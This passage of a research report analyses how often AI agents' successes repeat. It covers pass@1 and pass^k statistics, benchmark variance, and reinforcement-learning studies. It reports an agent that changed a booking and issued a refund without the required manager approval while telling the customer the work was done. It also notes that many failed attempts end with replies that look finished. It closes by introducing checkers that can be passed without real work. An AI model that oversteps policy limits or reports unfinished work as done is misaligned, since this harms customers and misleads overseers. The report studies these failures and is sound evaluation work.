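- **No state-changing action (2.9%).** The agent looks things up and never makes the required change.

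In one failed attempt, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for write access. The policy required the agent to handle this as a new access request. Instead, the agent tried to grant the access directly, received an error because the employee already had access to the application, and did not recover.

Tool errors dominate partly because an attempt with several faults gets the first label that applies, and tool usage comes first in the order. The shares also combine failures on tasks that an agent never passes with failures on tasks that it sometimes passes. The 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed account for about 62% of its failures, while the 54 that Qwen3.8-27B never passed account for 22% of its failures. The breakdown therefore gives little information about why an agent fails a task that it passed on an earlier attempt.

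A user would often not notice such a failure. In 81% of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent called at least one tool that changes records and then ended with a reply that appeared finished. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error.

### The chance that an observed success repeats

If an engineer picks a task at random, runs the agent once and sees it pass, how likely is the agent to pass again on a fresh attempt?

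Let p be the agent's chance of passing a given task, and let E denote an average over tasks. The first attempt passes with probability E[p]. Attempts at one task are independent once p is fixed, so two attempts both pass with probability E[p²]. The chance of a second pass, given the first, is therefore

E[p²] / E[p],

which is pass^2 divided by pass@1. An agent that passes every task with probability 0.6 has a repeat chance of 0.6. One that always passes 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a repeat chance of 1. The value is never below pass@1, because observed successes come mostly from tasks on which p is high.

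The chance that a success does not repeat is E[p(1 − p)] / E[p]. This form is useful because several studies publish some measure of p(1 − p) but not the chance of a repeat.

Li and colleagues do not report it either, but their figures for Qwen3.8-27B allow an estimate. Assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. With a = 0.62 and b = 0.58 the curve gives:

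- pass@1 of 51.7%, against a reported 51.70%
- pass@20 of about 91%, against 89.35%
- pass^20 of about 11%, against 10.93%

For a Beta distribution the repeat chance equals (a + 1) / (a + b + 1), here 1.62 / 2.20, or about 0.74.

This estimate is weakened by the upward bias in the reported pass^20. A curve that matches pass@1 and the strict share of tasks passed 20 times (7.5%) gives a chance of about 0.70 that a success repeats, but it fits pass@20 less well.

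Li and colleagues' appendix on uncertainty makes it possible to check the number without assuming any curve. It separates two sources of variation in observed pass rates, real differences between tasks and luck within each task. The calculation for Qwen3.8-27B runs as follows:

1. The standard error of its pass@1 is 1.56 percentage points over 507 tasks, so the observed pass rates have a variance of 507 × 0.0156², or about 0.123.
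2. Subtracting the part due to luck in 20 attempts leaves about 0.117 as the variance of p itself.
3. E[p²] is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the repeat chance is 0.517 + 0.117 / 0.517, or about 0.74.

Both methods indicate that roughly three in four of this model's first-attempt successes would recur on the next attempt. The same calculation gives 77% for Kimi-K3, 85% for GPT-5.4, and 94% for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra fails 42% of its attempts.

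A success found by searching through many attempts is weaker evidence of repeatability than one seen on the first try. Suppose an engineer runs Qwen3.8-27B 20 times on every task and picks at random from the tasks with at least one pass. She is as likely to pick a task with a single lucky pass as one with 20 passes, so the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds drops to about 0.58 (the average pass rate, 0.517, divided by the share of tasks with at least one pass, 0.894). For Claude Opus 5, the chance drops less, to 0.84.

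### Ten runs of a coding benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues ran a similar experiment on software repair. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and feed the results back to it. They tested each pairing at two temperatures, one of them zero, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories.

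The best and worst of the ten runs of each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation for any pairing of model and scaffold, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in the nano-agent scaffold.

A benchmark score averages 500 tasks, and most of the changes on individual tasks cancel out, so a spread of a few points between runs can accompany many changes in which tasks the agent solves. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the scaffold its developers trained it with, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The standard deviation between its runs was 1.5 points. If tasks vary independently, the variance of a run's score is E[p(1 − p)] / 500, where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task, which makes E[p(1 − p)] about 0.11.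 Two runs would then disagree on about 22% of the tasks, even though their scores would usually be within three or four points of each other.

This puts the chance that one of DeepSWE-preview's successes repeats at about 0.67. A Beta distribution fitted to its pass@1 and pass^5 gives 0.71. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so "about 0.7" is as precise as the data allow.

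The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, can matter as much as the model. Devstral-2, a larger model tuned for programming, solved 63.5% of tasks in the nano-agent scaffold, and its successes had about a 0.9 chance of recurring. In R2E-Gym it solved 34.9%, and the chance was about 0.7. A repeatability figure therefore applies to a model and scaffold together, and may not hold for another set-up.

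### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University asked whether newer models are more dependable as well as more accurate. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

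Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. That score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, stayed low, and even the newest models did not reliably score higher on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order.

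Surprisingly, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study's online dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, attributes this to larger models having more solution paths available. That may partly explain it, but a model that fails a task every time also receives a perfect score for outcome consistency on that task, and weak models consistently fail many tasks.

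On the τ-bench tasks, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5* page lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829, while its *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists 20.5% and 0.761. These numbers fit three runs on each of the 26 tasks, not five, because 62 and 16 passes out of 78 runs give those accuracies. If so, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on 7. Haiku's runs agreed on the other 19 tasks, and it failed at least 16 of those every time.

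The two agents have similar outcome consistency, but the chance that a success repeats is about 0.92 for GPT-5.5 and 0.56 for Claude 3 Haiku. The same pattern appears on GAIA, where the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Consistency on GAIA* page includes one agent with 20.0% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with 71.5% and 0.70. A success by the weaker agent would repeat about half the time, and one by the stronger agent about 85% of the time. The finding about small models is therefore weak evidence about how often their successes repeat.

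With few runs, the formula also overstates agents' consistency. On a task with p = 0.5, the true consistency is 0, but the formula gives an average of 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. The conference version corrects a mistake readers found in how an early preprint stated the calculation, but this small-sample bias remains.

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Agents were more accurate on the cleaned set, but their consistency did not reliably improve. One would expect this if a wrong answer key causes the same correct work to fail on every run.

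Rabanser and colleagues also varied the conditions. They reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, and renamed or reordered the fields in tool responses. Most models performed well despite failing tools and changed formats, but some lost much of their accuracy when requests were reworded. The scores compare total accuracy before and after each change, so they can miss instability. An agent that began failing five tasks and solving five others would still get a perfect score.

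The next table expresses results from all three studies as E[p²]/E[p]. The last column is calculated from the published figures, and the two τ-bench values are based on very little data.

| Agent | Benchmark | Source of the data | pass@1 | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | ThinkingBox-Bench | Li and colleagues | 66.5% | 0.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ThinkingBox-Bench | Li and colleagues | 58.3% | 0.94 |
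| GPT-5.4 | ThinkingBox-Bench | Li and colleagues | 65.4% | 0.85 |
| Kimi-K3 | ThinkingBox-Bench | Li and colleagues | 57.4% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ThinkingBox-Bench | Li and colleagues | 51.7% | 0.74 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | Bjarnason and colleagues | 63.5% | about 0.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | Bjarnason and colleagues | 34.4% | about 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, 26 tasks | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 79.5% | 0.92 |
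| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench, 26 tasks | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 20.5% | 0.56 |

An agent that has completed a task once is much more likely to complete it again than its pass@1 alone would suggest, but for most of these agents a repeat success is still far from guaranteed.

### How many re-runs a claim needs

The number of attempts required depends on whether the claim is about one task or a whole benchmark.

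#### Claims about a single task

Suppose an agent passes one task 20 times out of 20. If its true probability of passing, p, were 0.86, it would do this about 5% of the time, so the result supports only the claim that p is above 0.86, with 95% confidence. In general, n passes without a failure give a 95% lower confidence limit of 0.05^(1/n) on p.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Passes in a row needed |
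|---|---|
| p is above 0.86 | 20 |
| p is above 0.95 | 59 |
| p is above 0.99 | 299 |

A single failure raises the number of attempts needed to support p above 0.95 to 93. By this standard, none of the studies above ran enough attempts to show that an agent is 95% dependable on any particular task.

These limits use only the results on the task itself. Results on similar tasks can justify higher estimates. If Qwen3.8-27B's pass chances follow the Beta curve above, the chance that it passes a task again is 0.74 after one pass, 0.82 after two in a row, 0.91 after five and 0.97 after twenty. The values for longer streaks depend heavily on the curve's shape near p = 1, where the data are least informative. Both approaches also assume that p stays fixed, which may not hold if a provider updates the model or the tools change.

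Attempts at difficult frontier tasks are expensive, and samples are often small. On a simulated network-attack range run by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, AI agents completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and, in later tests, in 6 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 65% for the earlier result and 26% to 88% for the later one, so the counts alone do not establish that the success rate rose. But an attacker needs only one success, and at a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of including at least one.

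#### Claims about a benchmark

Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks provide less information than 10,140 independent observations would. If an agent has passed a task 19 times, the twentieth attempt adds little information about how it would do on other tasks. Li and colleagues therefore compute their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping all 20 attempts at a task together, which statisticians call clustering by task.

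The standard error of Qwen3.8-27B's pass@1 would be 0.50 percentage points if all its attempts were independent, but it is 1.56 after accounting for clustering by task. Its 10,140 attempts therefore estimate pass@1 about as precisely as 1,000 independent attempts would. For Claude Opus 5, whose results on a task rarely change between attempts, the equivalent number of independent attempts is about 600, not far above the number of tasks.

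More attempts at the same tasks do little to reduce this error. With five attempts per task instead of twenty, Qwen3.8-27B's standard error would grow only from 1.56 to about 1.68 points. Adding tasks is therefore the better way to get a precise pass@1 for tasks of this kind, but repeated attempts are still needed to find out which tasks the agent can be trusted with.

When two agents are compared on a fixed set of tasks, the choice of tasks adds no sampling error, so only the variation between runs matters. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many full runs of SWE-bench Verified each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs per agent, a 2-point difference takes 9 and a 1-point difference takes 36. Many published comparisons use one run,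 so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Even a gain detected with 36 runs per agent applies only to those 500 tasks, and an estimate of the gain on other repairs would also include error from the choice of tasks.

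## Before-and-after studies: whether training makes success more repeatable

Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B differ in too many ways for their repeat rates to show what reinforcement learning contributed. A cleaner test is to run one model many times on each task, train it with rewards from an automated checker, and then repeat the runs on the same tasks.

### Three models trained on ThinkingBox

The most direct before-and-after result is in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a second Microsoft blog post about the benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B passed 38 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts before training, and 107 after 50 steps of GRPO.

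In one task, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. The untrained model changed the room without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller it was done. After training, it didn't change the booking or the payments in any of the 20 attempts. The original mistake was fairly repeatable. Because it would have pleased the customer, only a check of the records against the policy could expose it.

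In the training that Li and colleagues describe, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if every check on the final records passed, and 0 otherwise. None of the training tasks came from the benchmark. To choose them, the researchers ran the untrained model n times on each candidate task, counted k passes, and modeled its chance of passing as a Beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into five bands and put each task in the band that held most of its distribution. For this model, they kept only tasks in the three bands between 0.08 and 0.90. For example, they would drop a task that the model passed on eight of eight attempts, because 81% of its distribution lies above 0.90.

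This left 187 tasks. Each training step scheduled eight attempts at each of 18 tasks, for a total of 7,200 attempts over 50 steps, or about 38 per task. The software replaced groups whose attempts all passed or all failed. Training used no KL penalty.

Li and colleagues also trained two other models with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the chance that a success repeats, calculated from their published standard errors or confidence intervals by the method used for the repeated trials above.

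| Model | Trained parameters | Training tasks | Best checkpoint | pass@1 | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | all | 187 | 50 | 51.70% → 60.78% | 0.74 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | LoRA | 168 | 20 | 32.94% → 53.17% | 0.63 → 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LoRA | 157 | 26 | 5.65% → 13.33% | 0.35 → 0.58 |

Part of the rise in the last column is automatic, because a model that passes more often also repeats its successes more often. To separate the two effects, let m be pass@1, and let ρ be the variance of the pass chance between tasks, as a share of the largest variance possible at that average, m(1 − m). The chance that a success repeats is then

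m + (1 − m)ρ.

If ρ had not changed, the higher averages would have raised the repeat chance to 0.79, 0.74 and 0.40. All three models exceeded these values because ρ also rose, from 0.47 to 0.58 for Qwen3.8-27B, from 0.45 to 0.60 for Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.31 to 0.52 for Qwen3.5-9B. Their pass rates on individual tasks moved towards 0 and 1, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found for GRPO in its own experiments. This is an improvement on tasks that move towards 1, but the rise in ρ could also partly reflect tasks that the model used to pass occasionally and no longer passes.

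The training pool contained almost no tasks on which Qwen3.8-27B was already close to dependable, because the filter removed them. The model still became dependable on many benchmark tasks it had never trained on. The loss of training signal near a pass rate of 1 therefore did not stop reliability from improving, at least over this range.

#### 38 tasks or 55

The untrained model passed 38 tasks every time, or 7.5% of the benchmark. Li and colleagues list a pass^20 of 10.93% for the same model, which would correspond to about 55 tasks. Their figure is higher because it comes from an upward-biased estimate that counts a task passed in only some runs as a fraction of a task. A task with 19 passes out of 20 counts as 0.95^20, or 0.36 of a task, and one with 18 passes counts as 0.12. Together, these fractions add about 17 tasks to the 38.

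The like-for-like comparison is therefore 7.5% before training and 21.1% after. Comparing 21.1% with 10.93% would understate the improvement. Li and colleagues' reliability table covers only the untrained versions, so the figure of 107 relies on the blog post.

#### How much the experiment establishes

Pass@1 rose by nine percentage points, too much for random variation between runs to explain. With 10,140 attempts before training and as many after, the standard error of the difference on these 507 tasks is about half a percentage point.

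The gain also held when the simulated customer changed. GPT-5 Chat played the customer during training and a different language model did so in the benchmark, so the agent had not simply learned how the benchmark's simulated customer behaves.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because the experiment has no comparison model trained another way on the same tasks, such as by fine-tuning on its own successful attempts. In Golubev and colleagues' software-repair study, a preliminary round of such fine-tuning accounted for about nine of the 28 points gained. Li and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which would inflate the results somewhat if they used the benchmark to choose it.

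The trained model is still not dependable. Its pass@1 is higher than GPT-6 Astra's (60.78% vs. 58.31%), but Astra passes more than twice as many tasks on all 20 attempts (231 vs. 107).

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, also improved unevenly. It went from 20% to 42% on retail tasks, which account for over half of its total improvement, but only from 1.2% to 2.4% on the bank's internal support tasks. An outcome-only reward provides little training signal on tasks that a model almost never passes.

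### Better recovery without better steps

The ThinkingBox figures show that attempts pass more often, but not which part of the agent's behaviour improved. The agent might choose better actions throughout, or make the same mistakes and fix more of them. To find out, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, before and after training. The training mainly used GRPO, with 16 attempts per task.

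Comparing individual actions required tasks on which a program can score each step. One was FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Its rules are simple enough to compute the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterwards. The other was DeepCoder-MT, a set of programming problems in which the agent submits a program, sees the test results and revises it. The score for each of these steps is the share of tests that the submitted program passes.

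Zhu and colleagues compared the untrained and trained models from the same intermediate states. The two models get into different situations, so comparing their average step quality over complete attempts would be misleading. The researchers collected states from both models' attempts in equal numbers, sampled 16 next actions from each model at every state, and compared the average scores.

The trained 4-billion-parameter model completed more tasks, even though it chose better actions in only 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states and 42.8% of FrozenLake states, and its average action quality was slightly lower. The same contrast appeared during training on DeepCoder-MT, where the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score for single steps, measured on a fixed pool of 512 states, fell by 0.097.

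The trained model's advantage appeared after mistakes. To create these situations, the researchers inserted a random move that took the FrozenLake agent further from its goal. On DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller language model damage the program until it passed fewer tests. The trained model now chose the better next action in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT states. When both models continued from these states to the end, the trained one succeeded more often:

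| Measure after a mistake | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, task completed | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT, task completed | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| BFCL, failed tool call corrected in the next action | 27.2% | 41.4% |

BFCL is a benchmark of tool calls. Its 191 test cases came from errors the two models had made, so they are more natural than cases with inserted errors. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool did not support. Repeating the call unchanged would have produced the same error.

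This also matters for ThinkingBox-style work, where most failed attempts include a tool error or failed lookup that the agent did not recover from. Better recovery could plausibly explain the gains there, but nobody has run the equal-state comparison on those models.

The evidence that single steps got worse is weaker than the evidence that recovery improved. A DeepCoder-MT agent receives test results, so submitting a rough draft to get feedback can be a sensible first move, but the step score counts it as a bad one. The FrozenLake score avoids this problem because it accounts for what can happen next, and the trained model also did slightly worse on it. However, FrozenLake is a toy problem, and both sets of results for standard GRPO come from a 4-billion-parameter model.

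### What happens when there is less room to recover

An agent that succeeds by fixing its mistakes needs turns in which to fix them. Suppose that an agent's first program is correct with probability a, and that each further turn repairs an incorrect program with probability r. Its chance of passing within T turns is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)^(T − 1).

Suppose training makes the agent slightly worse at first drafts, lowering a from 0.40 to 0.35, but much better at repairs, raising r from 0.10 to 0.30.

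| Turns allowed | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | pass^5 before | pass^5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 51% | 68% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 77% | 97% | 0.27 | 0.88 |

With ten turns, the trained agent looks dependable, and repeating the test with ten turns would confirm it. But a user who allowed only one turn would get worse results than before training, so the agent's repeatability depends on the turn limit.

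Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B as pass@8, the percentage of tasks passed at least once in eight attempts. InterCode-SQL is a benchmark of database queries, and BudgetMix is the remedy they propose.

| Benchmark | Quarter of the turns: untrained | GRPO | BudgetMix | All turns: untrained | GRPO | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
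| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Ordinary GRPO helped on all four benchmarks when models had the full number of turns, but on none when they had a quarter as many. The largest reversal was on DeepCoder-MT, where the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 with a quarter of the turns fell from 42.8% to 31.5% after training.

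The tighter limit does not make any task impossible on DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL, where one correct submission is enough. It does rule out some tasks on FrozenLake and BFCL, but Zhu and colleagues calculated that many of the tasks the models failed there were still solvable within the limit.

Irreversible actions, like turn limits, can prevent an agent from recovering from a mistake. For example, an agent may refund a customer and then notice that the refund needed approval. It may reverse the entry, but the money may have already left, and a strict check of the records would probably still find the extra transaction. A benchmark that allows retries can therefore overstate how dependable an agent would be at work that must be done right the first time.

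#### BudgetMix

BudgetMix varies the turn limit during training. For each group of attempts, the software draws a limit at random from ten values between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt includes the limit and the number of turns remaining, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. The reward is otherwise unchanged. Short limits make it more important to act well early, and the model can still practice recovering from mistakes when the limit is long.

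This raised pass@8 above ordinary training by an average of 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters, across both models, all four benchmarks and three training algorithms. With all the turns, the average gain was about one point. The quality of single steps stayed level or rose slightly during training.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that success became more repeatable. Pass@8 needs only one success in eight attempts, and the reported results do not include pass^k for any condition. Pass@8 can also understate improvement. If training makes a model's results on each task more uniform, eight attempts add less to its score, so its pass@8 can fall even while its pass@1 rises. The reversals in the table may therefore be smaller for single attempts.

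BudgetMix models also knew their limit in advance. A user whose software cuts the agent off without warning might see less benefit.

Zhu and colleagues also tried rewarding individual steps. On FrozenLake, two methods made the gains much more stable across turn limits: rewards based on the exact value of each move, and GiGPO, which assigns credit to single steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. On BFCL, where no program can compute the true value of a step, GiGPO did about as well as ordinary GRPO.

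### Does training only concentrate what the model could already do?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. In the second case, called sharpening, pass@1 rises while pass@k for large k stays level or falls.

Sharpening is desirable when the goal is repeatable success, even though it sounds like a disappointing result. On a task the model already passes about half the time, raising the chance of passing barely changes pass@20 but can greatly increase pass^20.

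In the ThinkingBox experiment, the untrained Qwen3.8-27B passed 415 tasks on some attempts but not all. The number of tasks passed on every attempt rose from 38 to 107 after training. Sharpening alone, which makes the model more consistent on tasks it can already sometimes pass, could account for that rise.

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems began with single-response tasks, mostly in mathematics. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly changes how often a model produces solutions it could already reach. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, and found that the starting model caught up with the trained one when k was large enough. Other researchers reported that year that longer training did let models solve new problems.

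#### Agents over many turns

Zhu and colleagues repeated the pass@k comparison with agents and got a different result. Their trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones as the number of attempts rose to 128 per task. They found the same with two other training algorithms, with two models outside the Qwen3 family, and on Terminal-Bench, a more realistic benchmark of command-line work.

When a task takes many turns, training can appear to give a model a new ability even if it only makes the model more reliable at each turn. Suppose a task needs ten correct decisions in a row, and the untrained model gets each one right with probability 0.5. It will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so 128 attempts have only a 12% chance of including a success. If training raises each probability to 0.8, the model completes the task on 11% of attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least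 once in 128. The model could already make each of these decisions before training, and even after training it would almost never complete the task five times in a row.

Zhu and colleagues' analysis of probabilities fits this account. On Terminal-Bench, the untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own, with average negative log-likelihoods of 12.20 and 10.25. For complete successful attempts, the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the untrained model's reached about 228 for attempts by the trained model and 26 for attempts by the untrained model.

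A value as large as 228 shows that the model's behaviour changed greatly, but not that it gained an ability. Averaged over all of a trained model's own attempts, this logarithm equals the KL divergence between the two models, so it is positive whenever they differ at all. It also covers the model's written reasoning, where small changes of style add up over a long attempt. The difference between the two models was still 186 among attempts of similar length, so length alone does not explain the gap.

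#### The order of training stages

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, offer a different explanation for the conflicting results. Developers usually pre-train a model to predict general text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate worked solutions, and finally apply reinforcement learning. Most evidence of sharpening comes from models that have been through all three stages, so supervised fine-tuning might be responsible for it.

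To test this, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. From each copy, they separately tried reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level mathematics.

After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, the same sharpening that others had found. Without the fine-tuning, it raised both. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model has less left to discover if it has already imitated solutions to the same questions.

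They conclude that sharpening is largely a product of the earlier fine-tuning. Their results also support a more modest reading, that the two routes differ more in how much each stage contributed than in what the finished model can do. Fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 substantially before reinforcement learning began, and from about 10 billion tokens of pre-training onwards, the direct route and the usual route ended with similar scores. Some of the direct route's gain may also come from better-presented answers, since the pre-trained copies could not reliably follow instructions and needed eight worked examples in the prompt, whereas the reinforcement-learning stage included a reward for correct formatting.

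The direct route also did worse on harder, competition-style mathematics. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pre-training increased the benefit of reinforcement learning on these problems. A model four times larger started with a higher score but did not gain more from reinforcement learning.

Their most relevant experiment for repeatability may be the one that averaged a supervised update with a reinforcement-learning update at each training step. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one worked solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning directly. A developer who chose this method for its pass@32 would get a model that solves more problems at least once in 32 attempts, but fewer on a single attempt.

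These findings are hard to apply to agents because the models had 1 billion or 4 billion parameters and gave single answers to mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k, which fits the explanation poorly if they started from the standard releases of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, since those had already been through supervised training. The number of turns and the order of training stages may both matter, but no experiment here varies the two together.

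### Consistency without accuracy

Both sides of that dispute measure correct answers. Training can also make a model give the same answer more often without making that answer correct more often.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took a model's written reasoning on a medical calculation, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and gave the text to five other models. They then measured how often pairs of those models reached the same answer, and how often the answer was correct.

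They did this before and after training two small models with GRPO.

| Trained model | Own accuracy | Accuracy of the five readers | Agreement between the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.46 |

Agreement and accuracy rose together for the Llama model, but for the DeepSeek model, the readers agreed more than three times as often after training without becoming more accurate. Two readers can agree on a correct answer only if both are correct, so the share of pairs that did so cannot exceed the average accuracy of 0.29. If these figures are exact, at least a quarter of the agreement after training was on wrong answers, but the margins of error are large enough that the true share could be quite different.

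This kind of consistency is different from an agent passing the same task again. Pal and colleagues did not test agents or repeated attempts by one model, and the gap appeared in only one of two cases. Still, the result counts against the common practice of accepting an answer because several models agree on it. If the models have all read the same reasoning, their agreement may show only that the text is persuasive.

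### New environments

A success that recurs on the benchmark may still disappear when the surroundings change. The studies here test this only in part.

Zhu and colleagues trained their terminal agents on one set of command-line tasks and tested them on another, Terminal-Bench. The trained models solved more of these unfamiliar tasks than the untrained ones when both had many attempts and enough turns. With fewer turns, the advantage became inconsistent, as it did elsewhere. The agents had therefore learned something that carried over to new terminal tasks, but the benefit still depended on having enough turns to recover from mistakes.

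Their tool-use agents were also trained in one set of tool environments and tested in another, on BFCL. With GRPO and all the turns allowed, pass@8 rose by 3.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 7.2 for the larger one, the smallest gain for each model among the four main benchmarks. Some of the benefit may have been lost in the move to new tools, although BFCL may also be harder to improve on.

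On DeepCoder-MT, the trained agent was also better at repairing inserted mistakes that a different model had made, so its recovery skill was not limited to its own errors.

Training on one subject can also damage a model's abilities in others. Bansal and colleagues tested their mathematics models on six general benchmarks and found that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. This suggests that direct reinforcement learning may preserve successes the model already had, but the result comes from a 1-billion-parameter model and average scores, so individual answers could have changed in both directions.

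None of these tests measures how many tasks an agent passes every time in a new environment. The ThinkingBox experiment comes closest because it changed the simulated customer, but that change is mild, since the tools and the kind of check stayed the same.

### New training runs

The trained Qwen3.8-27B came from a single training run. Its 107 dependable tasks describe that model well, but a second run with the same settings might produce a model that is dependable on different tasks or fewer tasks.

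Chance has the most influence on tasks that the model rarely solves. The ThinkingBox schedule gave each training task about 38 attempts. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, and training on other tasks does not change that rate, there is a 46% chance that all 38 attempts will fail. Two runs with identical settings would therefore differ about half the time in whether they saw any pass. One run might see a success early, reinforce it and then succeed more often, while the other never has a success to reinforce.

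Li and colleagues' filter protects against much of this because it drops tasks with an estimated pass rate below 8%. A task with a pass rate of exactly 8% has only a 4% chance of producing no passes in 38 attempts. However, the filter also means that the model never trains on the tasks it fails most often.

When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to copies of their model from early in pre-training, between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, the model improved with some random seeds but not with others. They think the failed runs fell into a distinct failure mode, and they report results from the runs that worked. In those runs, reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, but someone who repeated the experiment once might see no improvement.

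On ThinkingBox, all three training runs improved both pass@1 and the chance that a success repeats. This is some evidence that the method works more than once, although each run used a different model. These results do not show whether the same tasks would improve if training were repeated.

To test whether training makes the same tasks dependable each time, one could train Qwen3.8-27B a second time and compare the two lists of tasks passed on all 20 attempts. Suppose that each run keeps the 38 tasks that the untrained model already passed every time and adds 69 of the 415 that it passed only sometimes. If the added tasks were random, the two runs would share about 11 of them. The overlap should be larger than that in any case, because tasks that the untrained model passed on most attempts need less improvement to reach 20 out of 20. A fair comparison would therefore match tasks by their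 pass rates before training.

The two lists would not match perfectly even if the trained models were identical. An agent with a 95% chance of passing a task has only a 36% chance of passing it 20 times in a row, so the task would often appear on one list but not the other. Comparing the number of passes on each task would be a better test of whether the gains recur than comparing which tasks had perfect scores.

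## Controlled experiments with faulty checkers

The training studies above assumed that the checker's verdicts were correct. To test what happens when those verdicts are wrong, some researchers deliberately introduce errors into a checker, train a model on its verdicts, and grade the result with a better checker. Others give already-trained agents tasks where they can pass the check without doing the work. Most of the training experiments use models that answer each problem in a single response, so they provide more evidence about learning from wrong rewards than about agents in particular.

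### Random errors weaken the signal

A checker's false-positive rate, a, is the chance that it passes an invalid attempt. Its false-negative rate, b, is the chance that it fails a valid one. On average a valid attempt earns a reward of 1 − b and an invalid one earns a, so the advantage of doing the task properly is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

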